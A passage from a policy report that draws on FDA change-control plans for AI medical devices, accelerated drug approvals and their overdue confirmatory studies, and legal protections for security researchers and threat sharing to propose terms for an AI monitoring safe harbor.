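*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The first version used only the scan. The update also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when any of these is missing. Staff from IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, took part in the study.

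IMVARIA's plan required the test to rule out a loss of ten percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version identified 34 of the 83, a sensitivity of 41.0%, and the new one identified 37, or 44.6%. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily, but the test didn't prove that the update was an improvement.

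The company had tested the first version on these same 300 patients, whose records dated from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them made the comparison quick and fair, because both versions ran on identical cases. But it couldn't show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners.

The ten-point margin was also wide. IMVARIA based it on the uncertainty in the first version's results, which is reasonable for a small test. But for the CT tool, a ten-point loss would mean 5,000 more missed bleeds a year. Ruling out a loss of three points instead of ten takes about 11 times as many cases, so companies have a reason to propose wide margins. Before authorizing the plan, the FDA has to decide how much loss patients can tolerate, because it won't review the test result before the update goes out.

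### What the company must keep, send and publish

Under a plan, the FDA expects the company to produce the same test results that it would otherwise have submitted, but to keep them in its own files under its quality system (the procedures and records that device makers must maintain). The 2024 guidance cites a rule that companies must keep such records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release.

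| Information | Company keeps it | FDA receives it | Public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Yes | In full, before authorization | A summary, without trade secrets |
| Tests of released updates | Yes | A summary of the changes, if the company later makes a new submission | Current performance, if the labeling follows the guidance |
| Failed tests | Yes | Not routinely | No |
| Results of monitoring in use | As the plan provides | Not routinely, unless the FDA requires it | Not required |
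| Serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Yes | Yes, under the ordinary rules | Yes, in MAUDE |

The guidance is weakest on monitoring. The FDA "anticipates" that companies will track safety and performance as they change their devices, and recommends that plans describe how. But most of the detail is in a list of questions for companies to consider. In one, the FDA asks whether there is a plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, "why is it not necessary?" A company could answer that its premarket tests are enough, and the FDA could accept that.

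The FDA can ask for more. Under section 515C, it can require a company to give notice when a device doesn't function as intended under the plan, and it can set performance requirements for the changes. A monitoring commitment in an authorized plan is also enforceable, because a company that ignored it would be departing from the plan. The CT company's plan could include the monthly comparison at 20 hospitals, the alarm at 49 misses, and a duty to tell the FDA whenever the alarm sounds. The FDA could probably get much of this without a new law, at least from companies that want a plan.

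### How many companies use plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorized the first of these 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

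Dabek and colleagues checked each plan for four elements and found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a user notification scheme for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%, which leaves about 12 plans with at least one missing. The missing elements may be in documents that the FDA sees but doesn't publish. Even so, hospitals can't check an update against criteria they haven't seen.

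Of the devices with a notification scheme, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% used notices in the software, 30% used direct messages and 18% used release notes. More than half used at least two methods. Radiologists are unlikely to reread the instructions for a tool they already use every day, so a safe harbor should require a direct message.

Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* gives a higher total of around 107 devices with plans in 2025. The total may be higher because it isn't limited to AI devices.

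Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to "unidentified barriers." They found that companies with differing levels of experience had gotten plans authorized, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the low use.

Timing is probably part of the reason, since the FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, when many of the 794 devices were already on sale or under review. Some companies don't need a plan because they don't expect to make major changes. Others may not know what their next version will look like, so they can't write a test for it. Competitors can also learn something about a company's intentions from its plan, because the FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes.

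### Whether plans make devices safer

No study appears to compare the accuracy or recalls of devices with and without plans. Ren and colleagues didn't include plans as a possible predictor of recalls, and Lee and colleagues focused on other features.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract information on 1,247 AI devices from FDA documents and looked for features that predicted a device's first report in MAUDE. Devices whose hardware differed from that of the older comparison device had 2.5 times the rate of first reports. Changes in software or algorithms were not clearly linked to reports of software problems (a ratio of 1.16, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 2.3).

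With an interval that wide, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to more than double. These changes had also gone through a new FDA review, which a plan lets a company skip.

Too few devices have plans for recall rates to answer the question soon. If the 43 devices with plans had the 2.1% recall rate that Ren and colleagues found for standalone programs, about one would be recalled. To detect a doubling of that rate reliably, researchers would need more than 1,000 devices in each group. They would learn more by measuring accuracy at the same hospitals before and after each update, and comparing updates made under plans with those the FDA reviewed individually. The 20 hospitals checking the CT tool, with 400 confirmed bleeds a month, could supply such data within a few months of a release.

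### What plans suggest for a safe harbor

PCCPs address one of the FDA's main objections to Harrison.ai's petition, which was that each maker would have judged its own monitoring plan. With a PCCP, the FDA examines the tests and pass marks before it waives the later review. The FDA has also put the first version through its usual checks, so the risk is limited to specified changes in a product it already knows.

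Patients can benefit from the time saved. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements. Suppose a new submission would have held up the CT tool's second retraining for five months. The update prevents about 1,900 missed bleeds a year, so the delay would have led to nearly 800 more missed bleeds.

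However, the low use of plans suggests that companies may not do much for this kind of reward. Suppose a plan costs the CT company $200,000 to prepare and saves $100,000 for each submission it avoids, so it pays for itself after two updates. If the FDA also required checks at 20 hospitals, at the $20,000 per hospital assumed earlier, the company would spend $400,000 a year on monitoring to save at most $200,000. It would refuse unless releasing updates sooner brought in enough extra sales to cover the difference.

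That is a reason to expect trouble with a safe harbor that demands active surveillance and offers only faster updates in return. The 5.4% figure doesn't prove this, because some companies may have had no changes to plan or been unable to satisfy the reviewers, rather than finding the reward too small. The FDA could help by publishing how many companies propose plans and how many withdraw them during review. Many withdrawals would suggest that the review is the obstacle. If few companies propose plans even for software they update often, a safe harbor will probably have to offer them more.

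## Getting promised drug studies finished

Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before anyone knows whether the drugs help patients live longer or feel better, as long as the companies finish the research afterward. This early approval is a much larger reward than faster updates. A monitoring safe harbor would similarly give AI developers legal protection in exchange for a promise to keep monitoring their systems, and the record of the drug program shows how often companies keep such promises.

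### What companies promise

Accelerated approval usually rests on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumor shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists. According to *Project Confirm*, FDA's web page tracking these approvals in cancer, patients have received the drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022.

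A confirmatory trial is one kind of postmarketing requirement, a study that the law obliges a company to carry out after approval. The FDA can also require studies of serious side effects and studies in children. For other questions, it can ask for a postmarketing commitment, which is a written promise to do a study that the law doesn't require. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) traces the power to require safety studies, and to fine companies that don't do them, to a 2007 law. Before that, the agency generally had to settle for commitments.

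The FDA's strongest power is to withdraw a drug's approval if the company doesn't pursue a confirmatory trial with "due diligence." This power dates from the original regulations, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025).

Congress strengthened the rules for accelerated approval after the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021. The agency's advisers had voted against ordinary approval, so it used accelerated approval instead, and three of the advisers resigned. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that the FDA plans to set the study's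 conditions, such as enrollment targets, by the day of approval.

The FDA explained how it would use the new power in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which was still a draft in May 2026. As Kaltenboeck and colleagues summarize the policy, a trial counts as under way if it has started enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date.

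### Late studies and studies never begun

At the end of September 2024, companies owed the FDA 1,636 required studies. The FDA's 2026 *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* classifies 70% of them as on schedule. More than half of those (616 of 1,147) had not started, but they count as on schedule because their planned starting dates had not passed.

Following a single year's studies over time is more informative, so the next table covers those that the FDA and companies agreed on in fiscal year 2018, which ended six years before the count.

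| Status in September 2024 | Requirements set in 2018 | Commitments made in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Final report submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Not begun, but not yet due to begin | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Released by the FDA | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

The FDA releases a company from a required study when the study has become impractical or useless, or when the company has withdrawn the drug. Some releases are reasonable, and the FDA sometimes replaces the old requirement with a new one. Still, the agency released companies from about three required studies for every five that they finished to its satisfaction.

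Companies fulfilled voluntary commitments far more often than legal requirements, but this doesn't prove that voluntary commitments work better. The legal requirements include many studies in children, which often can't start until researchers have safety data from adults. The FDA also has reason to use its legal powers for the most serious questions, which may take longer to answer.

The same report gives the number of studies behind schedule under each of the FDA's powers. (The table leaves out 18 studies of drugs for emergencies such as anthrax attacks, which companies can't run until an emergency happens.)

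| Type of study | Main penalty for not doing it | Open in September 2024 | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial | Withdrawal of approval | 113 | 17% |
| Safety study | Fines and a ban on sale | 885 | 25% |
| Study in children | Seizure or a court order, but no fines or withdrawal | 620 | 41% |
| Voluntary commitment | None specific | 386 | 20% |

Among the legal requirements, lateness is least common where the penalty is most severe. Companies may be responding to the penalties, but trials in children would be slow under any rule, and the low figure for commitments shows that penalties aren't the only factor. The FDA also has trouble getting basic information from companies, which owed it 750 yearly progress reports in fiscal 2024 and failed to deliver 101 of them (13%) during the year.

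*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* covers 338 required studies in children for drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies had completed 24.3% of the studies that had come due by their original deadlines. More than half received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. Ten years after a drug's approval, companies had finished 59.5% of the studies, although 92% had been due. An extension resets the deadline in the FDA's statistics, so the 41% in the table understates how late these studies are.

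Confirmatory trials have a better record. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. One overdue trial was for a lung cancer drug that about 35,000 Americans were eligible to take.

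HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug center granted from 1992 to 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* reports that companies took 48 months on average when they did finish.

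The FDA has defended its record by pointing to older approvals. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, an agency official says that only 6% of products given accelerated approval at least ten years ago are still on sale without confirmatory evidence. Some of these are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which has too few cases for a trial. The figure is fair, but it doesn't capture delays, because it leaves out drugs that were confirmed or withdrawn only after nine years.

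Companies may now be getting full approval faster. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* reports that the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months for 1992–2014 to 33.6 months for 2015–2025. Some of that drop is misleading, because both figures cover only drugs that have completed the process, and the slow ones among the recent approvals haven't yet done so. Companies with approvals from 2021 to 2025 expect to need a median of 47.4 months.

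### Studies that stay in the drawer

A company can finish a study and tell the FDA the result without informing doctors. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* covers drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. Most of the commitments concerned product quality, and 15% were for clinical studies. Companies had posted results for nearly all the clinical trials in a public registry, though usually after the FDA's deadline for submitting them. The results of about half the trials had not appeared in a medical journal.

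Observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning treatments, are more likely to go unreported. *Tracking the timely dissemination of clinical studies* describes an investigation of 558 such studies that companies had registered with German authorities. The investigators found journal articles for five of them and no results from any in the regulator's public database of side effects. Monitoring an AI tool would also be an observational study.

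Outsiders can't always tell whether a required study exists. *Postmarket studies required by the US FDA for new drugs and biologics* (2018) examined 437 requirements for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. The typical public description of a requirement was 44 words long, and for 30% of the studies there was too little information to tell how far they had progressed.

### When the answer is no

Some trials finish on time and show that the drug doesn't work. Most companies then withdraw the drug for that use when the FDA asks. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

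Three companies have contested a withdrawal. Genentech fought for 11 months to keep Avastin approved for breast cancer after the follow-up trials failed. The maker of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, contested its withdrawal for 30 months. Under the 2022 law, the FDA needed only seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma.

If the hypothetical CT tool's detection rate fell to 85%, it would miss 8,750 extra bleeds in the 30 months it took to remove Makena, compared with about 2,000 in seven months.

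The FDA doesn't always withdraw a drug when its confirmatory trial fails to show a benefit. Agency staff call an approval that continues after such a failure "dangling." The agency may leave the drug on sale while the company runs another trial, if patients have few alternatives and there is a reason to blame the trial instead of the drug. This can be sensible, because trials sometimes fail through bad design. But it gives the company more time to sell an unproven product, and patients already taking a drug often fight to keep it.

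The FDA's handling of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how strong that pressure can be. Confirmatory research missed its main goal, yet the agency granted full approval for children who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. Several patients then died of liver failure. The FDA bypassed its normal withdrawal procedure and demanded that the company stop all shipments, then partly reversed itself after parents objected. In January 2026, it removed the approval for patients who can't walk, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

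Confirmatory trials can also uncover harm. The FDA approved Andexxa in 2018 to reverse the effects of blood thinners in emergencies. In the later trial, 14.6% of patients on Andexxa had dangerous clots, against 6.9% of those who received usual care, according to FDA figures quoted by IntuitionLabs, which works for drug companies. Andexxa came off the market in December 2025, more than seven years after its approval.

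### What only came out after approval

Serious safety problems can emerge even after full approval. Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that, of 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 (32%) later had safety problems serious enough to lead to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a public safety alert. The first such event typically came about four years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so in most cases doctors needed better information rather than a ban.

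The Vioxx case changed the law. Merck began selling this painkiller in 1999. A large trial published the next year found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't settle the matter, and the FDA had no power to order a trial that would. In 2004, a Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug as among those on placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx after some 20 million Americans had taken it.

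Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the problem. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient had one, the doctor had no particular reason to blame the painkiller.

Doctors also fail to report most of the harms they notice. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports with the side effects investigators found by other means. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Official reports therefore captured about 6%, close to the 5% assumed for the CT tool.

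In 2020, Miller and colleagues compared the US vaccine reporting system with medical records and found that it had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, depending on the vaccine. Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that begins soon after the injection. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that appears later, the range was 12% to 64%. A regulator therefore can't measure the capture rate for one product and apply it to another.

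In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system that didn't depend on reports. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and became fully operational in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but store copies in a common format. The FDA sends them the same computer program, and each runs it and returns totals. The agency can then compare the number of people harmed with the number who took the drug.

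The pilot proved useful when the FDA received a surge of reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a blood thinner it had approved in 2010. The reports made the drug look worse than warfarin, the older treatment. But the insurance records showed that new warfarin users had serious bleeds at 1.8 to 2.6 times the rate of new dabigatran users. Doctors were probably reporting bleeds more readily because dabigatran was new.

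That first comparison was crude because the two groups of patients differed. A later FDA study of Medicare patients accounted for more of these differences and found that dabigatran caused fewer bleeds in the brain but more in the gut. Regulators can use health records to correct a misleading set of reports within months, but they may need years of further work to get the details right.

Sentinel would currently be little help with the CT tool, because an insurance claim shows that a patient had a head scan but not whether software analyzed the image, or which version. Hospitals would have to add the log described earlier.

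The FDA has required studies less often for devices than for drugs, and makers have sometimes stopped selling a device instead of studying it. In 2012, the FDA ordered the makers of surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to study its complications. Most stopped selling it. In 2019, the FDA ordered the last two companies to stop selling it for pelvic organ prolapse because they hadn't shown that its benefits outweighed its risks. Patients may be better off without those products, but researchers learned nothing more from the companies that left. A regulator that wants data should therefore specify what happens to an unfinished study when a maker withdraws its product.

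### Terms for an AI safe harbor

The clearest lesson from drugs is that the study should begin before the reward is granted. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the trial was already running when the drug received accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began later. Easy trials may both start and finish sooner, so an early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But there is good reason to expect some effect, because patients are reluctant to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor.

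The 2022 law seems to have changed what companies do. Of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one had a confirmatory trial under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

The maker of the CT tool wouldn't have to recruit patients, but it would have to persuade hospitals to share their records. It has more reason to do that before it gets legal protection, so a safe harbor should start only when all 20 monitoring hospitals are sending data.

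Its milestones should be public and count confirmed cases. A company can call a study "ongoing" for years, but anyone can check whether it has published results for 800 bleeds by the end of the second month. The next table shows a possible schedule, assuming the hospitals confirm 400 bleeds a month.

| Deadline | What the CT company must have done | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before protection begins | Received usable data from all 20 hospitals | Protection doesn't start |
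| End of month 2 | Published results for 800 bleeds | Public notice, and one month to catch up |
| End of month 6 | Published results for 2,400 bleeds | Protection ends for later scans |
| Every 6 months after that | Published results for another 2,400 | Protection ends for later scans |

With 2,400 bleeds, the 95% interval around a 92% detection rate is about 1.1 percentage points either way, compared with three points in the premarket test.

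Protection should end automatically if the company misses a deadline in the last two rows. An accelerated approval continues until the drug company gives it up or the FDA acts, so the drug company benefits from delay. Automatic expiry would remove that benefit. The regulator could grant one three-month extension for a reason outside the company's control, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and would have to publish the reason.

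Europe's conditional drug approvals last one year, and companies must apply to renew them. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares how companies met their obligations in Europe and the United States. The median delay was six months for European conditional approvals and 29 months for ordinary ones. This is some evidence that expiry dates help, although the conditional approvals may have involved different kinds of studies. But every open European obligation in the sample was behind schedule, so an expiry date does little if regulators routinely renew approvals.

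Expiry deals with missing studies but not with bad results, so the regulator also needs the power to end protection early. The statute should state in advance which results are bad enough to justify that, for example an annual alarm that the company can't explain or correct within 60 days. The regulator would then have less room to give in to pressure, as the FDA seems to have done with Elevidys. It would also have less reason to fear the consequences than the FDA does when it takes a drug away from patients, because hospitals could keep using the CT tool after the company lost its liability shield. If the protection was relief from premarket review, though, the company would have to pass that review or stop selling, and hospitals that relied on the tool might resist as the parents did.

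Drug studies are a poor model for the timing. A drug is the same molecule four years after its approval, so the results of a late trial still apply to what patients are taking. If the CT company updates its software twice a year, a four-year study would end with results for a version several updates old. The schedule therefore repeats every six months, and a major update should restart it.

AI companies also have fewer excuses for being late. Researchers running a cancer trial have to find willing patients and then wait to see how long they live. The CT tool creates a record each time it runs, and the 20 hospitals would confirm 2,400 bleeds in six months of ordinary work. However, these records can show only how often the tool is right. The most reliable way to learn whether patients recover better because of the tool is to randomly assign some patients or hospitals to do without it. A company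 that has promised such a trial will face many of the same delays as a drug maker, including the reluctance of patients and doctors to go without a product already on sale.

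## Protecting those who disclose security flaws

A drug company usually runs the studies of its own drug, so the FDA knows whom to pursue when a study is late. With software, outsiders find many of the dangerous flaws, and they can be sued or even prosecuted for looking. Governments and companies have responded with several kinds of legal protection, which people often treat as one.

The protections cover three parties. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on a hospital's network can delete the hypothetical CT tool's flags. The researcher wants protection for having tested the tool without permission. The company wants relief from some of the FDA's reporting rules while it repairs the flaw. A hospital that catches an intruder using the flaw wants to warn other hospitals without risking a lawsuit over the network records it shares.

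### Promises to researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorization and also allows the owner to sue. A researcher can break this law even if they only want to report a flaw. An organization can remove much of the risk by giving permission in advance through a vulnerability disclosure program, which tells outsiders what they may test and how to report what they find.

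US civilian agencies must have a vulnerability disclosure program. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which it presented as a way to make it easier for the public to report flaws (CISA 2020). According to Infosecurity Magazine, agencies had 180 days to publish a policy.

Under CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, an agency first lists the systems that are open to testing. A directive gave agencies two years to include all their systems on the internet. The agency then declares that research done in a good-faith effort to follow the policy is authorized, and that the agency "will not recommend or pursue legal action" over such research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the agency will make the authorization known.

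Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it exists. They can't flood a system with traffic or trick employees into giving up passwords, and they must stop if they come across sensitive data. They can report anonymously. The agency acknowledges reports within three business days if it has contact details, and researchers give it a reasonable time to fix the flaw before they publish.

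An agency can make this promise only for itself. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the 1986 act. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act, and must inform the deputy attorney general before going against the specialists' advice.

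Like other enforcement discretion, the policy doesn't stop the maker of the CT tool from suing. For this reason, Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns researchers not to treat the policy as a firm assurance. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds that state hacking laws still apply and that some are broader than the federal law.

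Belgium has gone further and put the protection into law. Since 2023, anyone acting without malice has been allowed to look for flaws in systems located in Belgium, even without the owner's permission. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency that receives the reports, describes strict conditions. The researcher must send a short notice to both the agency and the affected organization within 24 hours of discovering a flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. Anyone who misses these deadlines loses the protection. The researcher can't demand payment unless the organization agreed in advance, and needs a written agreement before testing certain systems, such as those of the police or major nuclear sites.

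| | Agency promise under BOD 20-01 | Justice Department policy | Belgian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | No legal action by that agency | No federal charges under the 1986 act | Limited defense under Belgian criminal and civil law |
| Time to report | As soon as possible | No fixed deadline | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| Publication | After a reasonable time for repair | No specific rule | Only with the national agency's consent |
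| Remaining risk | Lawsuits by others | Civil suits and state charges | Foreign law, or a court finding that the researcher broke a condition |

The strongest protection in the table also restricts publication the most. A Belgian researcher who found the flaw in the CT tool couldn't publicly name the product without the agency's consent. If the agency hasn't decided within 90 days of a formal request, the researcher may assume it has no objection. Some delay is sensible because publishing the flaw would help intruders until the company repaired it. But this reason doesn't apply to most failures a monitoring safe harbor is meant to detect. Nobody can exploit the fact that the tool misses 15% of bleeds, so hospitals should be told immediately.

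### What the reporting figures show

CISA runs a shared website where researchers can report flaws to many federal agencies. CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) counts 40 participating agency programs. According to SC Magazine's *Public researchers tipped feds to 1300 valid vulnerabilities last year*, researchers had sent 4,091 reports by the end of 2022, of which 1,330 (33%) were valid. Agencies rated 192 of the flaws as critical and had repaired 1,119. Repairs took 38 days on average, though that average probably excludes flaws not yet repaired, some of which may have been the hardest.

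The program clearly finds real problems, but how much the legal promise contributes is less clear. Bugcrowd, a company that helps run the website, reports 1,094 valid flaws in 2023, up 82% from 2022. The promise was the same in both years, but eleven more agencies joined in 2023, which could explain part of the increase.

Bugcrowd also says that agencies using the website received an average of 155 more reports than those that didn't. Every civilian agency has to make the same legal promise, so something else must explain the difference. A convenient form and an audience of experienced researchers probably help. Larger agencies, which have more to test, may also have been more likely to join.

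The Belgian figures can't show whether the law increased disclosures either. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Key figures 2025* (2026) lists 219 disclosed vulnerabilities for the year, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison and doesn't say how many were valid. The agency also actively recruits researchers. It promoted its safe harbor at a hacking conference in September 2025, and two months later 71 people took part in a two-week event to test government systems, according to Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Final event of #HTG2025 celebrates Belgium’s Ethical Hackers* (2025). Any increase after 2023 could come from this publicity as easily as from the law.

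Payment is another possible cause. In 2016 the Pentagon ran its first bug bounty, a program that pays for valid reports. More than 1,400 people registered, and participants found 138 valid flaws in less than four weeks. Participants received permission and the chance of a reward at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

Rewards also attract bad reports. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions, many written with AI. The lead developer estimated in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports described real flaws. A program that offers legal protection but no payment gives people less reason to send in guesses.

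No before-and-after study appears to have isolated the effect of legal protection on the number of flaws researchers report. The best evidence comes from surveys. In one published by the US Commerce Department in 2016, 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. That makes an effect likely, but its size is unknown, since people may say a lawsuit would deter them and then report anyway. A country that adopts a law like Belgium's could learn more by counting valid reports for two years beforehand and keeping its publicity and rewards steady afterwards.

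### Relief for device makers that repair flaws quickly

When a medical device company corrects a device to reduce a risk to health, it normally has to report the correction to the FDA within ten working days. In December 2016, the FDA issued guidance on the cybersecurity of devices already sold, in which it said it didn't intend to enforce this rule for serious security flaws if the company met four conditions.

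The flaw must not have caused any known death or serious injury. Within 30 days of learning about it, the company must tell its customers, suggest temporary protections and prepare a plan for the repair. Within 60 days it must test the repair and distribute it. It must also belong to an information sharing and analysis organization, a group whose members exchange warnings about security, and give that group a copy of what it told customers. (Routine patches for flaws that pose little risk didn't need a report in the first place.)

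For the CT tool, the company could tell all 200 hospitals by day 30 to separate the tool from the rest of their networks, and send out a tested repair by day 60. If it did both on time, it wouldn't have to report the correction to the FDA; otherwise, the ordinary rule would apply again. But if the notice on day 30 counted as the start of the correction, the report would be due around day 44, before the company could know whether it would finish by day 60. A careful company might file the report anyway, in which case the exemption would do little for it.

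Sixty days is also too short for some products. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published findings about St. Jude Medical's heart devices that the security company MedSec had brought to it. Muddy Waters had already bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. An FDA-approved software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States did not arrive until August 2017, and patients had to visit a clinic to receive it. The maker of the CT tool can update its software remotely, so it would have a much better chance of meeting the deadline.

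The FDA does not seem to have published how many companies used the relief, how many of the flaws were real or how quickly companies fixed them. That is partly a result of the bargain, which gives customers and other companies earlier warnings but gives the regulator fewer reports, and so less information to judge whether the scheme works.

The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA still referred companies to it in 2025, when it revised its advice on security before sale. Congress has made much of the work compulsory. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet has had to include a plan for monitoring and repairing security flaws, with a procedure for handling reports from outsiders. The company must also supply patches and a list of the device's software components. Makers of new devices therefore no longer need the relief from reporting as an incentive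 to do this work. The relief still matters for older devices that haven't gone through a new application, and it still rewards a company that acts quickly.

### Protection for sharing threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn each other or the government about attacks. A warning typically contains a threat indicator, such as the internet address an intruder used. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) says the protection extends to antitrust law, which might otherwise make competitors wary of cooperating. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the protection also covers specified kinds of monitoring. Companies have no duty to share anything, but those that do must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

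The act protects the hospital when it shares a record of the intrusion into its CT tool, but not from patients who say it should have kept the intruder out.

CISA set up a free service in 2016 that lets participants exchange cyber threat indicators automatically. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, tracks how many organizations used it.

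| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants nearly tripled from 104 in 2016 and then fell by 65%, though the act was in force throughout. Legal protection may have been necessary for some of these organizations, but it wasn't enough to keep them. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit participants.

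The number of indicators depends mostly on a few large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators, stopped. It recovered in 2024 because a security company joined and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to everyone. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 2 million at most.

A large total is also weak evidence that the indicators were useful. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information during 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing. The later report doesn't give the share of indicators that proved correct or measure how quickly anyone acted on them. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied. The private participants interviewed considered the service useful, though those that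 had left it might have disagreed.

The act also protects companies that share information privately through industry groups. The government's service doesn't count those exchanges, so in that respect these figures understate the act's effect.

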